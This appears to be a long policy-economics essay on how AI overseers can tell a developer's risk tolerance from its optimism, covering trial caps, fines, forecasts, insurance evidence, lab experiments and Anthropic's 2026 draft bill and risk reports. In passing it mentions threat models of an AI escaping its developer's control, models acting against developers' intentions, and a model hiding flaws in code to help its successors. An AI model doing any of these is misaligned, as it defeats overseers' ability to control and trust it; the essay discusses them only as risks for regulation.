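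The tax on expected harm charges developers in advance, using the overseer's own estimate. This stops the optimistic developer from releasing to everyone, but the developer still runs too large a trial because it is 90% sure that the results will be good enough for a full release, and so values them more highly. The overseer could correct for this with an extra charge, but the right charge depends on what the developer believes. If asked, the developer would claim to agree with the overseer to avoid the charge. Raising the tax for everyone would make the other developer's trial too small.

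The *two-stage rule* doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs. In the first stage, the overseer uses its own estimate of the harm to decide whether to allow a full release or only a trial, and it caps the size of the trial. In the second stage, it reviews the results and either permits a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this achieves the social optimum. Every developer in the model wants to sell to at least as many people as society would like, so each chooses the largest trial allowed. Their identical choices form a pooling equilibrium, which in this case is what the overseer wants.

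Taxes fail only at the trial stage, where the overseer needs exactly the right number of users. After the trial, taxing away all of a developer's revenue has the same effect as a ban. A tax could also fix the size of the trial if it took all the revenue from any developer that chose a different size, but such a tax would amount to a cap.

In this model the firm's hidden trait is optimism, but the same reasoning applies to risk tolerance. The cautious firm in the running example puts the cost of a catastrophe at $100bn, as society does, so it would choose a trial on 0.5% of users without being told to. The bold firm puts it at $10bn and would release to everyone if allowed, so it would expand its trial up to the cap. The rule would work less well for a developer more cautious than society, because that developer might run too small a trial and delay a useful product.

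### What changed in the 2026 revision

In an earlier draft of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), the developer always suffered from the harm as a household does. The revision adds χ and shows that the two-stage rule also works for a developer that suffers none of the harm. In both versions, the rule still works if developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause.

The revision also covers irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. A trial would not help in these cases because its results would come too late to change anything. The regulator should allow a release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. In the example, it would have to refuse every untested model, including the half that carry only a 0.5% risk.

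In a new section on regulation in practice, Guerreiro and colleagues write that making developers pay for realised harm works better if developers know much more about the danger than regulators do, largely agree with regulators about it, and can be held to account for the damage. The two-stage rule works better if disagreement is large and damage is hard to measure or to trace to one model. They stress that trials are meant to teach both sides something new, not to sort developers by type.

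They also report that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a firm would restrict a release to learn about its dangers. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example.

The model's main weakness for catastrophic risk is its assumption that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. A single trial user could be enough to start an epidemic with an AI system's help, and an AI system could escape its developer's control without any customers. In such cases, a small trial could carry nearly as much risk as a full release, so the overseer would need to rely on expert testing under tight security.

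### Why tolerance might still matter

A cap makes a firm's tolerance irrelevant only if the overseer can measure risk for itself. If the overseer's tests catch half of the 5% models, the cap works no better than the half-enforceable promise did, and the bold firm's chance of catastrophe with each new model is 1.5%. The cautious firm's chance is still 0.25%, because it shelves its dangerous models whether or not the overseer notices them.

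A cap on releases doesn't cover risks that a developer takes before release. Suppose a firm could speed up its research by using a shelved 5% model internally, which would be worth $0.2bn but carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The cautious firm would put the expected loss from a catastrophe at $1bn and leave the model switched off. The bold firm would put it at only $0.1bn and use the model. Without breaking the cap, the bold firm would raise its chance of catastrophe with each new model from 0.25% to 0.75%, three times the cautious firm's. The overseer could extend the cap to internal use, but it would then have to find out which models each company has internally.

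Inspectors are also scarce. Suppose each firm has a new model, and the overseer has only one team that can reliably identify a 5% model. Sending the team to the cautious firm achieves nothing, but sending it to the bold firm cuts that firm's risk from 2.75% to 0.25%. If the overseer chooses at random, the bold firm's risk averages 1.5%. Knowing which firm is bold therefore doubles the average reduction in risk from sending the team.

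As with false statements, large enough fines could make up for infrequent inspections. If a firm has a 50% chance of being inspected and loses the release when inspectors find a 5% model, a fine of more than $1bn would deter even a firm that did not care about catastrophes at all, because a release earns only $1bn. The overseer would need to know what a release is worth and be able to collect the fine, but it wouldn't need to know the firm's tolerance. Fines are a good answer to the shortage of inspectors, but they don't help when tests miss the danger.

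### Rules that discourage firms from looking for harm

The overseer also needs someone to investigate the danger. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. The more the firm investigates, the less likely it is to develop the product successfully. The regulator can act only after the product goes on sale. The regulator can then investigate within a budget, and it can fine the firm if there is proof of harm. It can also ban the product, although the law may require proof for that too.

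The regulator in this model cares about consumers and fine revenue but not the firm's profits, which makes it too cautious. Figueroa and colleagues show that the right combination of fines, budget and legal powers can lead it to make the best decisions for society. But under any such combination, the firm spends nothing on investigating harm.

When nobody knows how harmful a product is, an efficient regulator leaves it on sale if the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value to society. Evidence from the firm could then only lead to a fine or a ban. If the expected harm is larger, the regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is acceptable. The firm gains nothing by showing this, because the regulator will investigate as much as it should only if it can collect the largest possible fines, which take all the firm's profit from any product the regulator allows.

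To make the firm investigate, the law has to distort the regulator's decisions, for example by letting the regulator ban products without proof while limiting its fines, and sometimes this isn't worthwhile. In one example, the product is worth 2 to society, and half of that is the firm's profit. If the expected harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules it spends nothing. Once the expected harm reaches 1.65, distorting the regulator's decisions becomes worthwhile, and the firm spends 38%, compared with an ideal of 43%.

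Competition reduces each firm's investigation further. In a separate example, a firm without rivals spends 47.5% of its resources on investigation. When two firms compete, neither investigates if the one that puts more into development will probably win the whole market. If luck matters more, each spends about 29% on investigation, and the chance that at least one discovers the harm is 50%, slightly higher than with a single firm.

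These results depend on the regulator acting only after the product is on sale. If the overseer in the running example instead blocked every model until a reliable test showed that its risk was below 2%, neither firm could release anything without the test. The bold firm would then pay up to $0.475bn for it, and the cautious firm up to $0.25bn. If models could be sold until someone found a problem, the test would cost the bold firm an average of $0.25bn in lost releases, so the firm would avoid it even if it were free.

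Requiring proof before release also has problems. Figueroa and colleagues find that it can make firms investigate too much and do too little to develop useful products. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that whatever a firm discovers becomes public. But a bold firm that could hide bad results would pay for a favourable test rather than an accurate one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026, Anthropic proposed a US law that would judge models by how dangerous they are, regardless of the developer's risk tolerance. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico revealed the draft on 16 October. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their most capable models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent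 risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

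This threshold sets a minimum size for the harm but no maximum probability. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900m in damage would not be enough for a halt. In the running example, a catastrophe would pass the $1bn mark whether its probability was 0.5% or 5%, so judges would in effect set the tolerance case by case when they decided how likely a harm had to be to count as "foreseeable" and "imminent".

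The draft also differs from the two-stage rule because it leaves a model in use until the department persuades a judge to halt it. A bold firm would therefore have little reason to look for problems itself, so finding them would depend largely on the evaluators. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the June proposal behind the draft, acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It also says that developers may shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

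Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and better on evaluators' access to information. But he thought it was much weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write further rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

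Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He said the draft took its thresholds from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes this reply and argues that the government should be able to halt a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. Anthropic's June framework had listed temporary halts of this kind as an option. Mowshowitz welcomes a provision that would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which would cover some of the risks a cap on releases misses. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the bill.

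### Whether backing a rule reveals the backer's tolerance

A firm's support for a strict rule is good evidence of caution only if it makes the rule much more likely to become law. A universal 2% cap would cost the cautious firm nothing and the bold firm $0.25bn per new model, so it meets the single-crossing condition. But if the bold firm's support raised the chance of a cap by only ten percentage points, that support would cost it an average of $0.025bn per model. The firm would gladly give its support in return for light oversight worth $0.2bn. It would be deterred only if its support raised the chance of a cap by at least 80 points.

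A firm's support for a weak rule reveals even less about its risk tolerance. If courts halted only one in ten of the 5% models, the law would cost the bold firm $25 million per model. The firm would gain overall if the law also replaced state rules that cost it more than that.

Opposition to strong enforcement is ambiguous too, because a cautious firm may oppose it out of distrust of the government. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock notes that the powers missing from the draft are the ones a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. If a government wrongly blocked one in five of a cautious firm's safe models, the firm would lose an average of $0.05bn per new model, so it might also want a judge to decide.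 Mowshowitz, less charitably, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone.

Comparing how several developers respond to the same bill is more informative. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over a proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. This is some evidence that the companies differ, but a company that already lets outside reviewers in also has less to lose from a law that requires them.

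The leaked draft has some value as evidence because Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices and not to impress the public. Cimino said it left out some of what the company would like to become law. Negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, so a modest first request suggests that Anthropic did not badly want stronger enforcement, unless it thought a stronger bill had no chance. Even if Anthropic did not badly want it, an overseer couldn't tell whether that was because the company would accept more risk than it admits or because it distrusted the officials who would have the enforcement powers.

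## Can tolerance be told apart from optimism?

A developer that releases a risky model may be willing to accept a lot of danger, or it may think there is very little. The two firms in the running example have so far agreed about p, the probability of a catastrophe, and differed only about L, the loss it would cause them. Suppose instead that the cautious firm, which fears a $100bn loss, believes a model carries a 0.5% risk, while the bold firm, which fears a $10bn loss, believes the same model carries a 5% risk. Each firm's expected loss is $0.5bn, which is less than its $1bn of revenue, so both release the model.

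Watching more releases doesn't solve the problem. If revenue varied from model to model, the overseer might notice that a firm released whenever it stood to earn more than $0.5bn and held back otherwise. The overseer would then know that p × L was $0.5bn, but not p or L separately, because a 1% chance of losing $50bn fits that record as well as the other two combinations.

The difference matters because evidence can correct optimism but not boldness. If good tests showed that the model's risk was really 5%, the cautious firm would expect to lose $4bn by releasing it and would hold it back. The bold firm would still release it, since it had already assumed a 5% risk. An overseer facing optimists should pay for better tests and share the results, but one facing bold firms needs penalties or a binding limit. An overseer that can't tell which it faces can still set the limit. This is partly why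 Guerreiro and colleagues favour direct rules when developers and regulators disagree about harm.

### Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the same behaviour equally well. Savage (1954) seemed to have solved it in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He showed that if a person's choices among bets follow certain consistency rules, the person acts as if they assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and a utility to every outcome, then picked the bet with the highest expected utility. An observer could work out both the probabilities and the utilities from the choices.

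But the probabilities are unique only if a given outcome is worth the same to the person in every state. The economist Edi Karni has stressed that this assumption is a convention, which choices among bets cannot confirm. If the value of money depends on the state, an observer can double the probability of one state, halve the value of everything that happens in it, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and predict the same choices.

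An overseer can't learn how likely a developer thinks a catastrophe is just from what it would pay for a bet on one, because the price also depends on how much the developer would value the money afterward. Suppose the overseer offers a ticket that pays $100m if the developer's model causes a catastrophe. A firm that thinks the risk is 0.5%, and would value the money as much then as now, will pay $0.5m. A firm that thinks the risk is 5%, but expects to be in ruins and to get only a tenth as much use from the money, will also pay about $0.5m. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the ticket would be worthless whatever its probability.

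Theorists have found ways around the problem, but each requires something besides ordinary choices. Jacques Drèze, who began this work in 1961 and collected it in *Essays on Economic Decisions under Uncertainty* (1987), considered people who can influence the event that determines what they win or lose. They would rather learn the stakes before acting than afterwards. Drèze showed that such preferences can, under some conditions, separate beliefs from values.

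A developer can also change the odds through safety work. The work described earlier, which cut a model's risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, was worth $0.1bn to the cautious firm and $0.01bn to the bold one. That comparison holds only if everyone agrees that the work removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. If it instead removes a fifth of the existing risk, the cautious firm, which puts the risk at 0.5%, and the bold firm, which puts it at 5%, both value the work at $0.1bn, so their spending again looks the same. Most safety measures, such as a filter that blocks a certain share of dangerous requests, probably come closer to removing a proportion of the risk than a fixed amount.

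*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) instead assumes that an observer knows both a person's real choices and what they would choose if the probabilities were some stated set of numbers. The hypothetical choices reveal the person's values, and the real choices then reveal their beliefs. An overseer could ask a developer, "If the risk were 5%, would you release?", but it would be difficult to get an honest answer.

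### Forecasts and shared evidence

Overseers could require developers to forecast the danger, then score the forecasts against what happens. Meteorologists have long used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who wants the lowest average score does best by stating their real belief.

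This works badly for small probabilities. Suppose a bold firm believes its model's risk is 5% but would save $0.2bn in oversight by forecasting 0.5%. The false forecast raises its expected Brier score by only 0.045², or about 0.002, so the overseer would have to charge about $99bn per point of Brier score to deter it. An honest forecast of 5% would then cost the firm about $89bn if a catastrophe happened, on top of the $10bn it already stood to lose. Assuming the firm could pay, its tolerance would fall from 10% to about 1%, so the overseer would have changed the tolerance it was trying to measure. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) showed more generally that scoring rules give distorted answers when a forecaster has other stakes in the event.

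Developers could instead forecast things that happen often, such as how soon outsiders will get around a new safeguard or when a model will reach a given level of skill. A firm that was repeatedly too hopeful about these would deserve less trust when it called a catastrophe unlikely. Such a record would be useful evidence of optimism, though a firm can predict broken safeguards well and still misjudge the much rarer chain of events that ends in disaster.

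An overseer can also look at decisions that a developer makes on evidence they have both seen. But they may still estimate the risk differently. Suppose a model's risk is either 0.5% or 5%. The overseer and the bold firm start out thinking the two values are equally likely, while the cautious firm is 99% sure that the risk is 0.5%. Everyone then sees a series of bad test results, each five times more likely if the risk is 5% than if it is 0.5%.

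| Bad results so far | Overseer's estimate of the risk | Cautious firm's estimate | Cautious firm | Bold firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75% | 0.55% | Releases | Releases |
| 1 | 4.25% | 0.72% | Releases | Releases |
| 2 | 4.83% | 1.41% | Holds back | Releases |
| 3 | 4.96% | 3.01% | Holds back | Releases |

After one bad result, an overseer relying on its own estimate would conclude that both firms tolerate a risk of more than 4%. It would be wrong about the cautious firm, which thinks it is accepting 0.72%. A second bad result makes the cautious firm stop, but no number of them would stop the bold firm, because the risk cannot exceed 5%. An overseer can therefore learn much more from how a firm's decisions change as evidence builds up than from any single decision. But a firm that was 99.99% sure would need five bad results to stop, and until then it would look just like a bold one.

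### Commitments tied to an outside measurement

An overseer can turn the hypothetical question into a real one by asking it before anyone measures the risk. The developer names the highest risk reading at which it would still release the model. An independent evaluator then tests the model, and the developer must withhold it if the reading is higher.

If naming a low number earns no reward, a developer that trusts the evaluator would never name one below its true tolerance, because that could only block releases it wanted. This holds whatever reading it expects, so optimism doesn't affect the number it names. If a firm names 2%, its tolerance is at most 2%. A firm that names 20% could still have a much lower tolerance, since it can hold the model back voluntarily. To learn the exact tolerance, the overseer would also have to force the firm to release whenever the reading was below its number,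 which no sensible overseer would do.

A firm's optimism affects its answer again once the answer earns a reward. If naming 2% brings the bold firm light oversight worth $0.2bn, but it would lose $0.5bn if the reading came back at 5%, it names 2% when it thinks the chance of that reading is below 40%. The overseer would then mistake a bold firm that expects good results for a cautious one.

Distrust of the evaluator causes a similar error in the other direction. A cautious firm that tolerates a 1% risk, but is convinced that the evaluator's readings are ten times too high, would ask to release at any reading up to 10%. Evaluators could reduce this distrust by first agreeing on the method with developers and testing it on older models. Despite this problem, a commitment of this kind seems the most promising available method, because the developer states its tolerance directly and somebody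 else estimates the risk.

### What insurance choices reveal

Insurance decisions reveal a developer's beliefs about risk more directly. Suppose an insurer offers developers $1bn of cover against a catastrophe for $20m. A risk-neutral firm that believes the risk is 0.5% would value the cover at $5m and decline it, while one that believes the risk is 5% would value it at $50m and buy it. If a risk-neutral firm buys the cover and then releases the model, it must think the risk is above 2% and tolerate a risk higher than its own estimate, so a purchase that looks prudent would identify the more risk-tolerant firm.

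That inference fails if the firm is risk-averse, since it might buy the cover even if it believed the risk was well below 2%. It also fails if the firm expects the catastrophe to bankrupt it, because the payout would go to victims and creditors. A risk-tolerant firm might then decline the cover and be mistaken for an optimistic one.

Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, show how to separate risk from risk aversion, using data on more than 100,000 customers of an Israeli car insurer between 1994 and 1999. Each customer chose a deductible, the part of a claim that the driver pays. The average customer could pay $55 more a year to lower the deductible by $182. A risk-neutral driver should do this only if they expect at least 55/182, or about 0.3, claims a year. Customers averaged 0.245 claims a year, yet 18% bought the lower deductible.

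Some of those buyers were more likely to have accidents, and others disliked uncertainty. Cohen and Einav could tell these explanations apart because they also saw the claims that each driver later made. They used the claims to estimate how accident rates varied, then used the deductible choices to work out how much risk aversion was needed to explain the rest. They estimated that a driver with average risk aversion would only just accept a coin toss to win $100 or lose $56. The median driver was almost risk-neutral, so a minority of very cautious drivers raised the average. Risk aversion varied more between drivers than accident rates did.

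However, even with all those claims, Cohen and Einav could separate drivers' attitudes to risk from their actual risk only by assuming that drivers know their own accident rates. A driver who overestimated the danger would look risk-averse in their data, and an overconfident one would look risk-tolerant. An AI overseer can't assume that a developer's beliefs about risk are accurate, because that is what it needs to find out.

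In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), Finkelstein and McGarry did have data on beliefs, from a 1995 survey that asked older Americans how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years. The average answer was 18%, and about 16% entered one. People who gave higher answers were more likely to enter a home, even after Finkelstein and McGarry accounted for what an insurer would know, and were also more likely to own long-term care insurance. Yet insured people used nursing homes no more than uninsured people, and if anything slightly less, although those two patterns would lead one to expect them to use more.

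The explanation was that careful people, who had flu shots and health checks and always wore seat belts, also bought the insurance. They were more likely than others to be insured and less likely to need a nursing home. They roughly offset the high-risk buyers, so an observer could infer almost nothing about a person's risk from insurance ownership alone. Similarly, AI developers might buy catastrophe cover because they were building dangerous models or because they were unusually careful, so an overseer that treated the purchase as a sign of either would often be wrong.

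### When the event has never happened

Both insurance studies depend on events common enough to count. About one driver in five made a claim in a given year, and one older person in six entered a nursing home. AI developers have never caused a catastrophe of the kind at issue, and overseers cannot wait for enough catastrophes to check developers' beliefs about risk. If five developers each released four models a year, and every model carried a 0.5% risk, the industry would average one catastrophe a decade. A decade without any would still happen about 37% of the time, and by then the models would have little in common with earlier ones.

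A driver also has some idea of their own accident rate from years of driving, and an insurer can compare it with other drivers' rates. For an unprecedented event, people can reasonably start from very different estimates given the same facts, and there is no record to show who is overconfident. A developer may not even have one definite estimate. Its staff may hold a wide range of views, and the firm may act on the lowest probability when revenue is at stake. The firm would then be choosing its beliefs to suit its interests, which is not simply optimism or boldness, and new evidence might not correct those beliefs.

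A firm's decision to release a model also depends on what it believes about its rivals. Suppose the cautious firm agrees that its model carries a 5% risk, but expects a competitor to release an equally dangerous one within weeks. If it thinks its own release adds only half a percentage point to the total risk, it calculates an expected loss of $0.5bn and releases the model. This is a third possible reason for the same release, and better tests of the model would not change the firm's mind.

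### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes more of the relevant material than most developers. In the Risk Reports it issues under its safety framework, it explains its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The table compares the ratings in the February 2026 report with those from August, as given in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

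| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI speeding up research too fast | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

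In both reports, Anthropic concluded that continuing its work passed a societal cost-benefit test. The reports therefore give a level of risk, a decision and the reason for it, which seems like enough to infer Anthropic's risk tolerance.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that, in the August argument, Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect after safeguards. Anthropic splits this into the probability that a problem occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The rating is therefore for a product, much like p × L, so a 5% chance of a $10bn disaster and a 0.5% chance of a $100bn disaster would get the same rating. Mowshowitz also doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" are strictly defined at all.

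Anthropic was more specific about new biological weapons. By Mowshowitz's account, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would use the resulting weapon, or release it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. With ten such groups, these figures give a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Anthropic gave.

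Anthropic also wrote that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and that it expected a new weapon to do at least ten times as much harm. If "hundreds of billions" means $200bn, the expected damage from new weapons is between $1bn and $400bn a year. Developers rarely publish both a probability and a loss for the same danger, as Anthropic did here. But the range is too wide to show what Anthropic's tolerance is, and it covers the whole threat, while Anthropic's decision depends on how much its own models add.

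The benefits are even harder to measure. In February, Anthropic argued that staying at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that others can copy, inform governments about AI and support especially useful applications. The August list of benefits, as Mowshowitz summarises it, includes restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview, supporting some safety laws and publishing the risk reports. Many of these benefits depend on Anthropic behaving more responsibly than its competitors. A company could therefore pass its own test because it accepts a lot of risk, underestimates the danger or overestimates how much good it does.

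A reader can learn more from the changes in the ratings, mainly about Anthropic's beliefs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but after discovering the gap it changed February's rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". This is how a firm that had been too optimistic should respond to evidence. To infer Anthropic's tolerance in February, a reader should use the rating it believed then, since a firm can't knowingly accept a risk it hasn't noticed.

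The higher misalignment rating is harder to interpret. According to Benzinga, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Such cautious labelling is easy unless a higher rating leads the company to act differently. Mowshowitz read the public arguments, found them weaker than expected and leaned towards "medium". If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is running a medium risk, but that doesn't show it is willing to. It may be like the cautious firm after one bad test result.

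Anthropic had no plans to publicly release its strongest model at the time, which it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), although it was using the model internally. Mowshowitz suggests this might be because the model was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. The decision would suggest an upper limit on Anthropic's risk tolerance only if the reason was danger, and even then a reader would need to know how large Anthropic thought the danger was. OpenAI gave a clearer reason for slowing the release of its Astra model that summer. Axios reports that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack skills.

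A reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's estimates respond to evidence and that none of the revisions up to August had been large enough to make it stop. The reports don't reveal how large a revision would have to be. When Anthropic discussed the danger that a model might hide flaws in code to help its successors, it wrote that it would pay for stronger protection "if required". Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic should say when that would be and commit to it in advance. If Anthropic did so, and let an outside evaluator decide when the condition had been met, the condition it chose would be much better evidence of its risk tolerance than another change in the ratings.

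## What experiments and other regulated industries show

Most of the arguments so far assume that firms and overseers calculate correctly. Economists have tested several of them on real people, and regulators of banks and chemical plants have long relied on what firms report about their own risks. In nearly all of this evidence, the hidden trait is ability, product quality or the danger of a portfolio, rather than risk tolerance. We can therefore learn from it how well actions and statements reveal something hidden, but less about whether they would reveal an attitude such as risk tolerance.

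### Signals and menus in the laboratory

In *Job-market signalling and screening*, Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008) compared the two approaches directly. At Royal Holloway, University of London, 126 people played a version of Spence's schooling game for 48 rounds, changing partners every round and occasionally switching roles. A worker's ability was either 10 or 50, with equal probability. Education cost a high-ability worker 9 and a low-ability worker 45, and did not increase output. Two or three employers then competed to hire the worker.

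In the signalling sessions, the worker decided whether to buy education and the employers then bid. In the screening sessions, each employer first posted two wages, one for educated workers and one for uneducated workers, and the worker then chose. In theory, screening should separate the workers completely, with able workers buying education and earning 50 and the others not buying it and earning 10. The same outcome is an equilibrium under signalling, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody buys education and everyone earns 30.

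| | Signalling, two employers | Signalling, three employers | Screening, two employers | Screening, three employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers who bought education | 60% | 72% | 68% | 49% |
| Less able workers who bought education | 10% | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Implied chance that an educated worker was able | 86% | 87% | 83% | 88% |
| Separating outcomes in the last rounds | 53% | 54% | 43% | 39% |
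| Pooling outcomes in the last rounds | 4% | 18% | 25% | 50% |

Education was an imperfect signal, but it would have satisfied an overseer that needs only 60% confidence. The absence of education was less reliable, since between 24% and 35% of uneducated workers were able. An overseer that treated every firm without a signal as bold would therefore make many mistakes.

The employers also took time to learn what education meant. In the first few rounds, they paid educated workers a premium that didn't cover education's cost of 9, and in one version of the game they paid them less than uneducated workers. By the end, the premium was between 16 and 21. Able workers who bought education early on mostly lost money on it, and Kübler and colleagues could not offer a rational explanation for these purchases. A developer considering an expensive signal would face the same problem, and it could not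 count on overseers having 48 rounds to learn what the signal means.

Screening produced fewer separating outcomes, mostly because employers offering menus bid too much for uneducated workers, who then earned about what they would have earned in a pooling outcome. Workers' decisions about education did not differ significantly between the two formats. A lone regulator has no competitor pushing it to offer bold firms generous terms, so the result is weaker evidence against menus in that setting.

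The workers made the more profitable choice from their menus about 90% of the time, and most of their mistakes were not buying education when it would have been profitable. This suggests that developers would probably choose sensibly from the two-track menu, so the overseer has the harder job of setting the right costs.

### Which outcome people settle on

The case for a promise not to release a dangerous model relied on the intuitive criterion, which assumes that an overseer who sees an unexpected promise will infer that only a cautious firm could gain from making it. *An Experimental Test of Equilibrium Dominance in Signaling Games* (Brandts and Holt, 1992) tested whether people reason this way, using five games based on Spence's model.

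In some of the games, subjects settled on the equilibrium that the criterion selects. But Brandts and Holt suspected that people form beliefs by watching what others do in the early rounds, instead of deducing what each type stands to gain. They designed a game in which early habits favored the equilibrium that the criterion rules out, and subjects moved towards it.

A year later, Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria or, in theory, which one the refinements select. The changes affected how subjects adjusted from round to round, and with some payoffs they reached the less refined equilibrium more often. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* later found that Brandts and Holt's account of learning predicts which way people switch,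 but not how fast.

*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* (1998) describes the experiment closest to the donation example. Firms knew their own value and could burn money to impress investors who didn't know it. The equilibrium dominance criterion often predicted behavior poorly when another equilibrium was better for everyone. Investors based their bids mainly on what they had learned from firms' earlier signals.

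The first few promises could therefore matter a great deal to an overseer. Suppose it judges promises by a running tally, and starts as if it had already seen two from cautious firms and two from bold ones. If bold firms make the first two real promises and the overseer finds out, its confidence in the next one falls to a third. Cautious firms would then have to make the next four promises to raise it to 60%. With only a handful of developers, those four promises could take years.

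A cautious firm might keep making promises during those years, since they require no sacrifice, but it would not keep delaying releases for no reward. The experiments therefore strengthen the case for an overseer announcing in advance what a firm will get for a particular promise and why, rather than waiting to see which signals emerge.

### Messages, silence and labels

People are more honest in cheap-talk experiments than theory predicts. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment with 92 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, most of them undergraduates. One player saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to another, who then picked a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender wanted the receiver to pick a number d higher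 than the true one. A correlation of 1 between the true number and the message would mean complete honesty, and 0 would mean that the messages carried no information.

| Conflict of interest (d) | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation | Receivers' predicted average points | Receivers' actual average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
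| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, messages became less informative as the sender's and receiver's interests diverged. But messages still conveyed some information when the gap between those interests (d) was 4, although in theory they should have conveyed none.

At d = 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. They trusted the messages too much. When senders reported a 5, the true number averaged 3.25. On Cai and Wang's figures, a receiver who chose 3 after that message would have earned about 80 points on average, while one who chose 5 would have earned about 70. Subjects showed no clear sign of learning over a session of 31 rounds.

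If bold AI developers were as candid as some of these students, an overseer could learn something by simply asking. In the running example, if a third of bold firms admitted to being bold, a claim of caution would raise the overseer's confidence to 60%. Counting on that candor would be risky. In *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) studied why people in such experiments tell the truth, and found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling matched the best response to what the senders believed. This suggests honesty depends a good deal on the situation, and a developer with lawyers and $0.2bn at stake may well see its situation differently than a student does.

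Silence misleads people too. In an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, unravelling should lead senders to reveal every number. Instead, they disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones, and they were right on average about how receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on the withheld numbers.

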